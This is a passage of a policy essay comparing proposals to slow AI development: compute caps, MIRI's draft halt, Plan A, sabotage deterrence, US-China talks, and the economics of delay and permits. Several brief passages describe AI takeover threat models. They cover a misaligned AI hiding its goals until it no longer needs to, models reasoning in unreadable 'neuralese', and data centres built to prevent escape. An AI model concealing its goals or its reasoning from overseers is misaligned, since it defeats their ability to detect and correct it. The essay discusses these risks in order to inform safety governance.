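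However, catching up with a leader is easier than overtaking one. Chinese developers probably stay within about seven months of American ones by copying them, and they would have less to copy if American progress slowed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that slowing AI development in the United States would therefore slow it in China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

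The exponent of 0.70 allows a rough test of his argument. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute could do research by itself at about a fifth of the leader's full speed. If the United States halted completely, China might catch up in seven months by copying and then pull ahead, but each year it would add only about as much progress as the United States used to make in 2.4 months. If American companies instead kept 15% of their compute for capabilities research, they would still move at about 35% of full speed, faster than China could alone. China could remain seven months behind, but that gap would represent only about two and a half months of progress at the old American pace.

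A moderate slowdown by one country is therefore much less likely than a halt to let a rival overtake it, as long as the rival stays short of chips. China would need a little over a fifth of America's compute, rather than a tenth, to match the slowed American pace without copying. Chip sales to China or a bigger Chinese chip industry could provide that. A much smaller lead may also worry American officials, even if China never overtakes the United States.

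### MIRI's draft: a halt that could last decades

Scher and colleagues at MIRI believe that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Under their draft agreement of November 2025, governments would stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers had solved that problem, which could take decades. People could keep using existing models in the meantime. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which other powerful states might join.

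The draft's example thresholds divide training runs into three groups:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need neither.

The upper threshold is a thousandth of Aguirre's ceiling, and a one-gigawatt site of H100s could reach it in about an hour. Companies could keep selling the large models they already have but could not train successors on that scale.

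No one would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would take 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴. They would draw only about 22 kW, as much as a common type of public car charger, so electricity meters would be little help in finding them.

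Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because each country would assume that the other was hiding chips. They also think tracking only new chips would leave enough old ones to train dangerous AI. Governments would instead use sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers to find existing chips. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to monitored facilities to check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. Controls built into the chips might later replace some of these inspections.

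The draft also bans research on better AI algorithms and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues regret this but consider it unavoidable. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, then within three years the cluster that inspectors must find shrinks from 16 chips to less than one. A sudden discovery could shrink it faster. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven. An entirely different approach to AI might need few chips.

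To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since a new one would suggest forbidden research. These checks might catch a company that used a discovery, but a researcher could keep an idea secret until the agreement collapsed. The ban would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars, but it would restrict many people's work.

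If somebody has already trained a model that can largely automate AI research, limiting training is not enough, and inspectors must also control what existing models do. Scher and colleagues say this would take more invasive measures, which they give as a reason not to wait. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

Members would first use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that broke or refused the agreement. If those measures failed, members could disrupt those countries' AI projects.

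### Plan A: delaying superintelligence until 2040

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, Thomas Larsen and five co-authors describe a deal under which AI would keep improving for most of the delay. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The authors present Plan A as a story with dates:

1. In 2029 the United States and China make a deal. According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, countries declare their computing facilities and stop training new models while they negotiate the permanent rules.
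2. In the early 2030s companies train models again, in monitored data centres and below a capability ceiling that both governments raise together.
3. In the mid-2030s they pause at models about as good as the best human experts. They use these models to work on alignment, inside data centres designed to prevent escape.
4. Around 2040, if the researchers are confident that they have succeeded, governments give AI systems the final say over a few matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

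The pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved. But in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, gives several reasons not to take too long. One is that treaties break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Another is that better chips and algorithms make it easier to train a dangerous model in secret.

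The plan would require companies to publish how they design, train and align their models, but not their customers' conversations. Researchers elsewhere could then look for dangerous practices or hidden political biases. Developers could still study new algorithms, but a consortium of the participating governments would decide which ones were too dangerous to use.

The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and send inspectors to each other's data centres. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre.

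The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a covert project with the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. The C^a model supports this. With 1.5% of a country's chips, a project would have about 5% of the country's research speed, so it would take 19 years to do what the country could do in one. However, the project's researchers could read everyone else's published research, so they would not have to discover it all themselves.

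The 98.5% also looks optimistic because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a fifth of China's total, which includes chips it bought legally or made itself. Inspectors would have to find more than nine in ten of the smuggled chips to reduce the hidden share to 1.5%. By 2029 those chips will be a small part of China's stock, but if smuggling continued at the same rate, newer smuggled chips would pose the same problem.

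*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan explains how governments would watch and destroy each other's compute but not how they would make decisions. For example, American regulators might think that models are safe enough to raise the ceiling while Chinese regulators disagree. If either government can refuse, it could hold up AI everywhere, but if neither can, the ceiling may rise whenever one of them becomes impatient.

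The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, and he recommends it only because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### Threatening to destroy data centres

Neither agreement can physically stop a government that decides to break it openly, but the threat of sabotage might deter one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no state could expect to dominate the others through AI, because its rivals could sabotage the project. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. To keep the threat stable, they proposed that governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

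According to Longterm Wiki, critics at MIRI and two policy research organisations, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt that this would work. A government might not notice a rival's progress in time, and nobody has settled which step would justify an attack. An attack on another country's territory could also start a war.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree beforehand to make their new data centres easy to destroy, an arrangement thezvi calls a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The United States would build its new sites in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that either could destroy the other's without bombing its homeland. American chips would also need regular permission messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction.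 If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the chips they had added since signing it and return to roughly where they started.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work fast enough. If an intelligence explosion took only days, a government that needed three days to confirm a violation might act too late. The cheating country could also copy its model's weights and best algorithms to another location before losing the data centres. It might defend the sites with troops, or secretly alter the chips so that they no longer need permission.

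A third major power would complicate enforcement. If Europe had some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of them alone. Each would have to trust the other to destroy those within its reach, and Europe and China might cheat together.

Forethought is most concerned that governments would not carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. The deal depends on their willingness to do so, but fear of retaliation would discourage them. In nuclear deterrence, the same fear keeps the peace by discouraging leaders from attacking.

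China would have particular reason to hesitate before punishing American cheating. In the plan's figures for 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Each country also keeps some chips in storage, out of the other's reach. The United States has ten times as many of these as China, the same ratio as before the deal. If China punished the United States, it would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

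The destruction would also have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then might make up most of the economy. Forethought points out that Nvidia got export controls on its chips removed, and expects far more pressure against destroying whole industries. It suggests that as the danger grows, governments could let highly reliable AI systems attack automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's industry before anyone could stop it.

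### What a broken deal could release

Plan A holds back progress on algorithms from about 2030 but lets the world's stock of chips grow, which creates an overhang. According to Forethought, compute in the plan grows about fivefold a year at first, reaching roughly 100 times the 2030 level by 2033. Growth then slows, but compute still reaches about 10,000 times the 2030 level by 2040.

The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it 25 times faster (5²), and a 10,000-fold increase about 600 times faster (5⁴). The table shows how long the explosion would last if it would have taken a year with the compute available in 2030. The last column uses a lower exponent of 0.4 for comparison.

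| When the deal breaks | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration by the Project's estimate | Duration with an exponent of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 58 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 9 days |

These figures extrapolate from a rough judgement far beyond anything researchers have observed. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they may not shorten an experiment whose steps must be done in order, so the figure of 14 hours is hard to take literally. But even 58 days would leave governments little time to discover what was happening, agree on a response and carry it out.

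Companies would also have a stock of published algorithms that the consortium had forbidden. A country that left the deal could start using them at once. By then, many more companies and countries would have enough chips for a dangerous project, so more of them could break the deal. Each might also be tempted to move first for fear that another would.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought notes that if an ordinary intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, building up chips for ten years could create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

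A national cap on research leaves a smaller overhang. If a company limited to using 15% of its compute for capabilities research could suddenly go back to 66%, it would have 4.4 times as much compute for that research and would work almost three times as fast. A regulator could soften the jump by raising the cap in steps, but a new government could abolish the cap overnight.

### Freezing chips instead of algorithms

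Forethought suggests reversing Plan A, so that governments would ban new AI chip factories and data centres, then let companies improve algorithms slowly. If the deal collapsed, AI progress would jump far less, because there would be no huge stock of new chips to redirect. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which defends the plan, accepts that a version limiting compute would answer this criticism and be easier to enforce. Inspectors can count factories and building sites, which they cannot do with new ideas for algorithms.

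The disadvantage is that more capable algorithms may be harder to supervise than larger models. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read for signs of deception. A more efficient model might reason in neuralese, long strings of numbers that only the model can interpret. Companies with plenty of chips can build capable models that still use readable text, but if the number of chips were fixed, they would have to use neuralese sooner to make progress. Forethought replies that researchers will have to learn to align such models eventually.

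Unlike new data centres, new algorithms can also leak to covert projects. Suppose algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year and every improvement leaked immediately. After about four and a half years, a project with 1.5% of the world's frozen stock of chips would have as much effective compute as the whole world had at the start. If the rules slowed improvement to 1.3-fold a year, this would take about 16 years. Better security would delay this, as would favouring algorithms that work well only on large numbers of chips.

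| | MIRI's halt | Plan A | Frozen chips, slow algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing and new ones allowed under monitoring | Grow about 10,000-fold from 2030 to 2040 | No new factories or data centres |
| Algorithms | Research banned | Research published, dangerous methods forbidden | Slow, controlled improvement |
| Main risk while it lasts | Secret research, and clusters too small to find | Covert projects that use published research | Leaked methods, and models that people cannot read |
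| Main risk if it ends | Monitored chips become available for training at once | An extremely fast explosion, with many possible participants | A race using better algorithms on the same chips |

MIRI's halt also leaves an overhang, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A country that left the agreement might quickly start training on chips that had been running AI services for customers. If governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take ten years or more, which would give other countries time to intervene. Scher and colleagues preferred to keep the chips for political support and for the value of existing AI services.

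Forethought is unsure which version is safer but would freeze hardware first. If the freeze proved a mistake, governments could allow more chips, although building them would take a while. If they instead started with Plan A and found they could not detect cheating quickly, they would have to persuade companies to destroy very valuable data centres and factories. This is a good reason to start with the freeze, since nobody yet knows how well verification will work.

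However, China might be less willing to sign a freeze than Plan A, because freezing the world's chips would preserve America's tenfold advantage. Alexander thinks China could accept Plan A partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The American worry about Plan A is that China would nearly catch up in chips and algorithms and could win a race if the deal collapsed. Forethought considers Chinese dominance quite possible in that case and fears that it would lead to a global dictatorship. It still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by more than it would increase the risk of Chinese dominance.

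### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The governments' actual talks are much more modest. After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, the two countries agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans call the talks a "super intelligence" dialogue (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese text calls the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The agreement was part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

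Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, both governments would have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which are serious enough to tell the other side about. An AI agent that broke into websites in the other country might qualify. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve for now.

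The governments planned the next round of the dialogue for November. Before Trump's trip to Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover how to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and give direct warnings of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said AI should not take major military action autonomously. That principle would presumably rule out the automatic strikes on data centres that Forethought discusses. China's state news agency said Xi had called on both countries to keep AI under human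 control.

On the same day, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation on AI, but mainly through open-source models and help for developing countries, which would spread AI rather than limit it.

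Chips remain a source of conflict. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American restrictions and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said after the summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions help preserve the American lead that would make a domestic slowdown less risky, but they also give China reason to build its own chip industry, which would be harder for outsiders to monitor.

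The September and November agreements do not require either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors or limit training. Still, the staged version of MIRI's treaty begins with measures to build confidence and share information, and a working incident channel could be one of those measures. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

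## Would limits make the growth of knowledge and wealth more gradual?

Most governments want the growth that AI promises, so they will accept a limit more readily if it slows that growth than if it ends it. Kokotajlo presents Plan A in these terms. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor's *View*, adding that people have to avoid the risks if they want the abundance. The argument that limits would make growth more gradual has four parts:

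- What AI systems produce, whether goods or discoveries, depends on how much compute and power they have.
- A limit on compute and power therefore slows the growth of wealth and knowledge.
- Slower growth gives workers, institutions and safety researchers time to adapt.
- People still get most of the benefits of AI, only later.

### When compute sets the pace of growth

Compute and growth would be most closely linked in an economy where AI could do all the essential work. The economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, concludes that output in such an economy would eventually rise in proportion to compute and labour, with more compute driving nearly all the growth. Wages would settle at the cost of the compute that could do the same work, and workers' share of national income would fall towards zero.

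In that economy, if a government let compute double every year, output would eventually double every year too. Better algorithms could make output grow even faster, because each chip would do more work.

People still do most of the work in today's economy and set its pace. Suppose AI did half of a hospital's work instantly, while staff did the other half at the old speed. The hospital could treat at most twice as many patients, however many chips it had. Bottlenecks like this are one reason to distrust models that predict very fast growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model whose default settings gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Epoch considered extremely unlikely.

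Economists and AI experts gave a much lower figure in a survey described in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They expected American growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, up from 2.4% in 2025, even if AI made extremely rapid progress by 2030.

If construction, regulation and people's habits hold growth to 3.5%, a limit on compute would do little harm to the economy. It would also do little to make growth more gradual, because growth would already be gradual. There might still be good reasons to limit what AI systems can do, but they would have to be about safety rather than economics.

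### Plan A's permits for robots and compute

The AI Futures Project expects compute and robots to become the main bottlenecks, and Plan A uses both to control growth. Member countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, where inspectors monitor it much as they monitor data centres. The governments jointly limit growth in the production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. In the scenario, the American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents.

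Companies need permits for their robots and chips, and can trade these permits. Governments set the number of permits, and the price depends on what the next robot or chip would earn. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to build and earns $110,000 a year, after running costs, for two years. A company would pay up to $200,000 for the permit. If governments issued twice as many permits, the extra robots would do less valuable work. If the last of them earned $60,000 a year, the price of a permit would fall to about $100,000.

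In the scenario, a robot permit costs about $200,000 in 2032. The American government pays out most of the fees from robot and compute permits to all American adults as a Citizen's Dividend. According to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*, the dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032 and reaches $1 million by 2035.

These numbers are roughly consistent. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the 2032 dividend would cost about $12 trillion. If the number of robots quadrupled to 80 million that year, companies would need 60 million new permits, which would raise $12 trillion at $200,000 each. The government would also need some revenue from compute permits, because it pays out only part of the fees.

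The compute cap looks less realistic. Five billion H100-equivalents is almost 250 times what manufacturers had sold worldwide through 2025. At the H100's efficiency, that many chips would need about 7,000 GW. If computing per watt kept improving by 25% a year for the ten years after the H100's release in 2022, they would still need about 750 GW. The United States uses about 500 GW on average. AI might design chips that need much less power, but if not, a shortage of electricity could stop companies from reaching the cap. Compute permits would then be worth little, because companies would pay for them only if permits ran out before electricity did.

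*The AI industrial explosion part 2* assumes that robots and AI replace all human workers but every industry keeps its present techniques. Energy production could then double in about four years, and again in about two. That is extremely fast by historical standards but too slow to reach Plan A's figures for the early 2030s. To reach them, AI would have to supply the labour and also invent better ways to build power plants and factories.

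### Growth of 85% a year

Accounts of Plan A's growth rate differ. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* gives 50% for 2032, while Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, give about 85% by 2032–33. They also put the ceiling at a doubling each year rather than a fourfold increase. The difference may arise because the fourfold ceiling applies to robots and chips, while the whole economy grows more slowly.

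World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s in the scenario, according to a footnote that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog. That would take average growth of 70% a year, which is broadly consistent with growth rising from 50% to 85%.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% in a year. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) summarises simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which full automation within 20 years leads to growth of about 18% a year.

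| | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| United States in 2025 | 2.4% | 29 years |
| Survey, with extremely rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation within 20 years | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Plan A in 2032, according to Windfall Trust | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Plan A in 2032–33, according to Rodriguez and Cox | 85% | 1.1 years |

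Growth under Plan A would be gradual only compared with an unrestricted intelligence explosion. At 85% a year, the economy would grow as much in one year as it does in 26 years at the 2025 rate. Davidson notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, so nobody has governed a country that changes this fast.

James Pethokoukis, a pro-growth commentator, finds the scenario's economics weak even if one accepts its claims about technology. In *Superintelligence soon* (Pethokoukis, 2026), he says that readers can reasonably dismiss a whole scenario if a key premise is plainly absurd. This goes too far for Plan A, because the main reason for the plan is the risk that AI systems escape human control. If growth were 3.5%, permits would be cheap and the dividend tiny, but that risk would remain.

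However, the growth figures can be criticized as forecasts. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation rather than a prediction, but says the effects it depicts are what it predicts would happen if governments adopted the plan.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes more specific objections from Krier, an AI policy researcher. He thinks the plan overestimates how fast AI will spread through the economy and how soon growth will become explosive. He also objects to its assumption that AI companies would keep making enormous profits after governments forced them to share their discoveries. This last objection matters for the dividend because companies that expect smaller profits will pay less for permits.

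A more sympathetic reviewer guesses that growth under limits would be 30 to 60% a year. He expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. China would want a cap based on the number of robots each country already has, because it has more, and American negotiators would object. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. He thinks they should leave robots out of the first agreement, but worries that a cap in 2032 would come too late for workers, since he expects a large shock to employment by about 2031.

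### Whether people could adapt

According to Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans would still have jobs by 2036–37 under Plan A, down from nearly half today, or about 163 million people. Over ten years, that would mean about 13 million fewer jobs each year, compared with a total loss of roughly 9 million in the 2008–09 recession. Some people would choose to stop working because of the dividend, but many would lose jobs they wanted to keep.

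A slower transition also does not prevent wages from falling. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages fall by about 85%. They also fall in a faster scenario, because in both cases machines replace the labour whose scarcity kept wages high. The extra time helps workers only if governments use it to give them another source of income. Plan A does this through the dividend. A country that adopted the limits without the dividend would postpone the loss of wages but do little else for its workers.

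Institutions might benefit more from a delay. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that people will still think at their present speed while AI systems think a hundred times faster. He expects AI assistants to help society adapt more quickly, but still calls the transition bewildering and scary. Legislatures and courts need time to learn from a new law before they can improve it. If the economy doubles every 13 or 14 months, a law that takes two years to pass will apply to an economy more than three times as large as the one its drafters studied.

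Safety research is the strongest reason to slow down. Kokotajlo argues that a misaligned AI system could hide its real goals until it no longer needed to, so researchers could not rely on waiting for a failure and then fixing it. They may also have to stop and redo a training run several times on the way to superintelligence, and safer methods may take longer. He doubts that even ten years would be enough for human researchers alone. He is more hopeful about a few years of work by a billion trustworthy AI researchers that are as capable as people and a hundred times faster.

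AI systems doing safety research would need many chips, so a very tight limit on compute would give that research more time but take away much of its workforce. This is a reason to limit capabilities research more strictly than compute as a whole.

### Knowledge has to wait for experiments

Wealth and knowledge can grow at different speeds. A country needs years to build power stations and homes, but it can copy a discovery in seconds. A limit on robots would slow construction without slowing discoveries made entirely on a computer.

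Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that knowledge about the physical world would grow slowly even with very intelligent AI. Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, points out that somebody still has to test each hypothesis, and a more intelligent researcher cannot make cells grow faster. One of his examples is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012.

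He defines intelligence as skill at choosing which hypothesis to test, given the same knowledge and compute. In his model, a system picks the best available hypothesis with probability b, and otherwise picks one at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress, the chance that a test succeeds is:

chance of success = b + (1 − b) × r

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is worth testing, so r is 0.1. An ordinary researcher with b = 0.1 then succeeds in 19% of tests, and a highly intelligent AI system with b = 0.9 succeeds in 91%. If a new treatment requires 20 discoveries, each building on the last, they would need the following time:

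| | Tests needed | At three months per test | At one hour per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary researcher | 105 | 26 years | 4.4 days |
| Highly intelligent AI | 22 | 5.5 years | 22 hours |

The AI system is almost five times as fast in both cases, but it still needs more than five years if each test takes three months. Similarly, in Luuk's simulations, even a system that always chose the best hypothesis took about 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long.

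Luuk also simulated steps that need authorisation. Suppose both researchers in the example must wait ten hours for approval at each of ten points, and each test takes one hour. The AI system would need 122 hours instead of 22, and the ordinary researcher 205 instead of 105, so the AI system's advantage would shrink from almost five times to 1.7 times. In Luuk's own digital scenario, approvals cut the advantage of a highly intelligent system over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

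Luuk therefore wants governments and companies to restrict what AI systems can know and do, rather than how intelligent they are. A developer could leave dangerous information out of a model's training data, and let the model give advice but not act on its own. Important actions would need approval from several people, and some would need a physical key. He adds that even a system of ordinary intelligence can do great harm if it controls enough money, weapons or infrastructure, or has a reliable set of instructions.

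Luuk's model supports the claim that experiments take time, but it is weaker evidence of how much intelligence can help. It assumes that a more intelligent system cannot design quicker tests or learn more from each one, and both would speed up real research. A laboratory can also run many tests at once if they do not depend on one another. How large the AI system's advantage is depends largely on the values chosen for b. Luuk describes the simulations as an illustration rather than an empirical model of AI systems.

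He also considers limiting intelligence itself. He argues that nobody will have time to reduce an AI system's intelligence if it improves quickly, and that if it improves slowly, people will also have time to restrict its knowledge and tools. But this argument is weak against a resource limit, which is in place before the system starts to improve. His other objections, the same ones Bostrom raised about stunting, are stronger.

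Luuk accepts that purely digital research can move much faster, and AI research is mostly digital. But AI experiments need chips, so a compute limit can slow AI research in much the same way that cell growth slows medicine. If Luuk is right about physical experiments, a compute limit is most useful in AI research, where those experiments do little to slow progress.

This also suggests that such a limit should apply to capabilities research, leaving biologists free to use existing models. Reducing the chips available to biologists who already wait three months for each result would add little safety, and they may choose worse experiments without AI's help.

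Restrictions on knowledge have their own drawbacks. An AI system that cannot read about dangerous viruses may be worse at developing vaccines, and one leak can undo years of secrecy. These restrictions would also be hard to combine with Plan A's rule that companies publish their AI research.

### What a delay costs

People could still benefit from AI during a delay. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped at its present capabilities, it would change society over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. Semafor's columnist agrees that current models could drive years of growth, but says this would take more data centres. A ban on new data centres would therefore put more of these benefits at risk than a cap on capabilities research would.

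The benefits that limits delay may be very valuable. RAND compared a future in which AI agents work autonomously with one in which people limit AI to tools. With agents, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points faster each year on average between 2025 and 2045, and ends up nearly four times as large as it does with tools. A constant gap of 3.8 points would make it about twice as large, so a few simulations with very fast growth may raise the average.

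RAND's comparison assumes that AI safety and alignment have already been solved, so it estimates the losses from restraint but leaves out the main benefit. One way to weigh the two is to ask how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile.

Suppose advanced AI will either kill everyone or end nearly all deaths from disease and old age. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of those alive. If people wait a year, 0.75% of them will miss the benefits. The delay breaks even for people alive today if:

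(1 − risk after the delay) × 0.9925 = 1 − risk without the delay

For a one-year delay, a risk of 20% would have to fall to 19.4%. By the same method, if the faster growth in RAND's comparison continued indefinitely, starting it a year later would leave income about 3.7% lower at every later date.

| Delay | Risk without the delay | Fall in risk needed, counting lives | Fall in risk needed, counting income |
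|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 0.7 points | 3.6 points |
| 1 year | 20% | 0.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 year | 50% | 0.4 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 years | 5% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10 years | 20% | 6.3 points | Impossible |
| 10 years | 50% | 3.9 points | 23 points |

"Impossible" means that the delay would do more harm than good even if it removed the risk completely. For example, more than 7% of the people now alive would die during a ten-year delay, so someone who puts the risk at 5% should not accept the delay on this basis.

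A short delay needs to reduce the risk by much less to be worthwhile. Measured in lives, the 15% cap on research compute, which Larsen and Dean expect to cause a delay of about a year, would need to cut the risk by less than one percentage point. Kokotajlo thinks AI would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, and he puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. If he is right, Plan A would cut the risk by more than 35 percentage points, which would easily justify a ten-year delay by either measure. But both of his estimates are guesses, and someone who starts from a much lower risk will reach the opposite conclusion.

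The table probably makes delay look worse than it is. It assumes that people get none of AI's benefits while they wait, but Plan A includes enormous growth and much better AI long before 2040. The income column also treats an extra dollar as equally valuable to rich and poor people. The table leaves out everyone not yet born, whose chance to exist depends on avoiding extinction.

A delay that left a stockpile of unused chips could raise the risk. Whether the extra years are a benefit depends on what people do with them.

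### Who gains from scarcity

A limit makes permits scarce, so their owners can charge for them. Patel says in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that scarcity determines where value accrues. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects work that people value because a human does it to remain scarce. But if governments ration robots and chips, much of the income will go to permit owners, and how governments distribute the permits will determine who owns them first.

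Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for the computation companies use to run AI models. They want to make AI more efficient, reduce emissions and help academics and small companies compete, rather than to slow AI. They note that emissions trading systems in the European Union, China, California and South Korea mostly give allowances away, partly to discourage companies from moving to places with weaker rules.

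One method, called grandfathering, bases each company's allowance on its past use. Suppose a company used 10²⁷ FLOP last year to answer customers' questions, and a regulator gives it permits for 90% of that, or 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If better methods let it answer the same questions with 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it can sell permits for the remaining 1.5 × 10²⁶. This rewards efficiency, but it also gives the most permits to the companies that already use the most compute. If governments gave away Plan A's robot permits in the same way, established companies would receive the $12 trillion that could have paid for the dividend.

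Another method, benchmarking, bases a company's allowances on its current output and a standard for how efficiently it should produce that output. A small, efficient company can do well this way. But companies that serve twice as many customers can receive twice as many allowances, so total computation can keep rising unless the regulator tightens the standard.

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal might even speed up AI. They cite DeepSeek as evidence that a shortage of chips encourages efficient methods. A laboratory that needs less computation to serve customers can do more research with the same chips. A scheme to slow AI would have to cap research as well and lower the cap as algorithms improved.

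If governments sell the permits, they can give the money to the public, but these payments may shrink as a share of the economy. The podcast Buying Into the Singularity describes Plan A's dividend as rising from $1 million a year to $10 million by 2040. If that rise takes five years, the dividend grows about 58% a year. The American economy would grow at more than 80% a year for most of that period, so the dividend's share of it would fall by almost half. Americans would all be rich by today's standards, but the people who owned robots and chips could become far richer than the rest.

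People in other countries have less reason to expect a share, because the American dividend goes to American adults. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) suggest that governments tax the use of AI models at the point of sale. A country without data centres could then tax its own citizens' use of foreign AI. This would spread the gains more widely than permits that only chip-owning countries can sell, but it would not cap compute.

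Governments could gain the most, from the revenue and the power to decide who may expand. They would also be tempted to raise the limit. If a government sold 120 million robot permits instead of 60 million and the price fell from $200,000 to $120,000, its revenue would rise from $12 trillion to $14.4 trillion. Voters who depended on the dividend might welcome the higher limit, even if safety researchers needed more time. A legislature could reduce this temptation by letting a separate safety authority, whose budget did not depend on permit sales, set the limit.
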